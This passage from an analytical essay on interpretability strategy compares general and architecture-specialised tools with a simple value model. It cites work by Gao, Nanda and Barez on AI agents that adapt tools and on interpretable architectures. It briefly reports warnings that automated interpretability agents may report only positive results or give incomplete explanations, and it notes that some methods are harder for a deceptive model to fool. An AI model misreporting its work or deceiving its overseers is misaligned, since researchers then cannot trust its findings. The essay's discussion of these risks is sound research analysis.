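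This conflicts with another argument for specialised work, that it can produce deeper explanations. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares shallow methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and deeper understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Deeper understanding also helps researchers predict which changes would break a safety method, whereas they can't tell when a detector will fail if they don't know why it works.

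Gao's argument is a reason to think that explanations can outlast the tools that produced them. For example, researchers worked out the account of induction heads from a transformer's matrices, but its general idea also helped them understand Mamba. Counting only the tools that still run after a shift would therefore underestimate s₂.

Deep explanations are still hard to obtain. Gao reports progress with circuit sparsity, which trains new models to be easier to interpret. In such a model, half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behaviour. The earlier circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small used more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, and it left the MLPs unexplained. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 small wasn't trained to be interpretable. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures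 the field has devised.

Nanda and colleagues doubt that near-complete reverse-engineering is achievable. One of their reasons is self-repair, the kind of compensation that backup heads provide in GPT-2 small. Wiblin reports, in his introduction to an interview with Nanda, that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding before competition leads companies to deploy human-level AI. If that is right, the v₂ of the most ambitious specialised work is low even without a shift. A commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues objects that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important scientific discoveries will prove useful. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of v₂, but it doesn't show that v₂ is high.

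The remaining argument for specialised work is that hybrids keep some attention and rely on it for most of their retrieval. This is the strongest reason to think s₂ could be 0.7 instead of 0.4.

Findings about attention heads can lose value even when every layer still uses attention. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models with standard multi-head attention and models with grouped-query attention. Intervening on the most influential single head changed 43 to 63% of answers in the standard models, but 20% in the grouped-query models. A method that looks for one decisive head might therefore work well in older models and poorly in newer ones.

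The same paper measured how similar different models' internal representations are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input, such as induction and factual recall, should generalise, but that findings about reasoning in late layers are unlikely to. The conclusion is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it, because models with similar representations can use them differently. The paper itself found shared features that had no causal effect.

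### AI systems that adapt tools

AI systems might greatly reduce the work of adapting a tool to a new architecture. Nanda and colleagues say some investigations are now systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. If agents could also rewrite tools, retrain probes and repeat old experiments, specialised work would benefit more than general work because it loses more value when the architecture changes.

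Let r be the share of the lost value that agents recover. The surviving share then rises from s to s + r(1 − s). With the earlier numbers, the two kinds of work are equally valuable after a shift when

1.5(0.4 + 0.6r) = 0.9 + 0.1r

which gives r = 0.375. If agents recover more than that, specialised work wins at every p.

This assumes only one shift, but AI systems could also help developers invent architectures, which would make shifts more frequent. Suppose agents recover half of the value each shift destroys, so that specialised work keeps 70% of its value per shift and general work keeps 95%. After one shift, specialised work is worth 1.05 and general work 0.95, but after two they are worth 0.74 and 0.90. Automation therefore favours specialised work only if it speeds up the adaptation of tools more than architectural change.

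Researchers would also have to check the agents' work. Barez and colleagues warn that automated methods can repeat the same error across every feature they analyse, report only positive results, and produce explanations that look rigorous but are incomplete. They recommend having experts review a random sample of explanations, such as 5%, and testing the agents on mechanisms that researchers already understand.

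A new architecture has few known mechanisms. An agent that looked for induction in Mamba only at the positions known from transformers might wrongly report that Mamba lacks it. General causal tests such as activation patching would help catch these mistakes, so making specialised tools easier to adapt would also make general tools more valuable.

### Architectures chosen for interpretability

Developers choose their architectures and could take interpretability into account, as OpenAI researchers say the company did when it limited looping in Astra. The model omits this choice and treats p as a fact that researchers can only estimate.

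*Prototype Transformer* (2026) proposes a more radical change, replacing self-attention with an alternative that should be easier to interpret and edit. The paper reports performance close to that of self-attention. If developers adopted this design, tools for attention heads would lose most of their value, but researchers would gain tools built for the new architecture, and interpretability could improve overall.

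The main obstacles are weaker performance and expense. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, notes that interpretable designs typically do worse than ordinary models on large, complex tasks. Nanda and colleagues see some progress but no sign that such designs will become cheap enough for frontier models. Barez and colleagues expect the analysis of ordinary trained models to remain important in the medium term, because developers still deploy models that aren't interpretable by design. The possibility of interpretable designs is therefore a reason to support research on new architectures, but not yet to stop developing tools for existing ones.

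Interpretability research can also influence new architectures that aren't designed to be interpretable. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better recurrent designs, including H3 and Based. HydraHead is a more direct example, since its developers used head analysis to decide where to keep attention. This influence makes specialised work more valuable. It may also help that work remain useful if architectures change, because developers who design a new layer to perform induction already know one mechanism to look for in it.

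### What insiders know

Staff at a closed company know the architecture of its current models and probably have a good idea of what comes next. Outsiders have to guess. The model can put a rough value on this knowledge. At p = 0.625, with specialised work keeping 40%, an outsider expects 0.94 from either kind of work. An insider who knows whether a shift is coming can choose general work if it is (worth 0.9) and specialised work if it isn't (worth 1.5). The insider's expected value is

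0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 1.5 = 1.125

or 20% more than the outsider's. This supports a division of labour in which insiders specialise in their own models and outsiders do more general work.

The case for this division is weaker than it looks from the calculation. Outsiders study the internals of open models, whose architectures are public, so they can specialise in Kimi K3 as confidently as Moonshot's staff can. However, they don't know what its successor will look like. Findings that hold in several open architectures are also more likely to apply to a closed model of unknown design, so outsiders have good reason to test theirs on more than one.

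Nanda and colleagues mention that insiders also have the advantage of access to frontier models, training data and large amounts of computing power. They suggest simple methods are especially useful to researchers outside AI companies, who have fewer resources. Most of the methods they recommend trying first, such as prompting, steering and probing, are also general.

### Where researchers stand

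The best-known disagreement about interpretability strategy is between pragmatic researchers, who try to solve measurable safety problems with the simplest method that works, and ambitious researchers, who want to understand networks completely. That disagreement is separate from whether to build general or specialised tools, so the table separates what each group has stated from what its arguments imply.

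| Researchers | Stated view on future models | Stated research priority | Implied view on tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Probably similar to current models if timelines are short | Measurable progress on safety problems | Start with general tools |
| Gao | Probably very different from current models | Complete understanding, starting with small models | Use specialised tools if they lead to general knowledge |
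| The MoSSAIC researchers | Structure likely to change | A framework that takes more account of context | Both kinds of tool are vulnerable |
| Barez and colleagues | How far current methods will apply is an open question | Depends on the researcher's goals and resources | Find out which methods and findings are general |

Nanda and Gao both seem to use methods that don't match their expectations about future models. Gao expects larger changes but studies detailed circuits in small models. Nanda and colleagues expect more continuity, at least if timelines are short, yet they mostly begin with tools that would survive a change. In terms of v and s, these choices are consistent if Gao thinks deep explanations would keep much of their value after a shift, and if Nanda and colleagues think simple tools are already more useful. Both beliefs are inferences from their arguments, since neither post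 estimates v or s.

Advocates of pragmatic and ambitious interpretability also agree on some points. Nanda and colleagues support ambitious work as one bet among several. They concede that basic research is more attractive to people who expect future AI to be fundamentally different, and suggest that those people study topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition. A commenter on Gao's post thinks complete human understanding of a model is unattainable, but still thinks many ambitious projects are more likely than pragmatic ones to apply to very different AI systems.

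Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones, and consider their aims largely independent of architecture. However, the best-known methods of all six come almost entirely from work on transformers. Barez and colleagues rate pragmatic work as having high scalability and a short time to impact. They rate ambitious work as having low scalability and a long time to impact, but as harder for a deceptive model to fool. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements. They don't recommend how to divide resources among the orientations, which they call an open problem.
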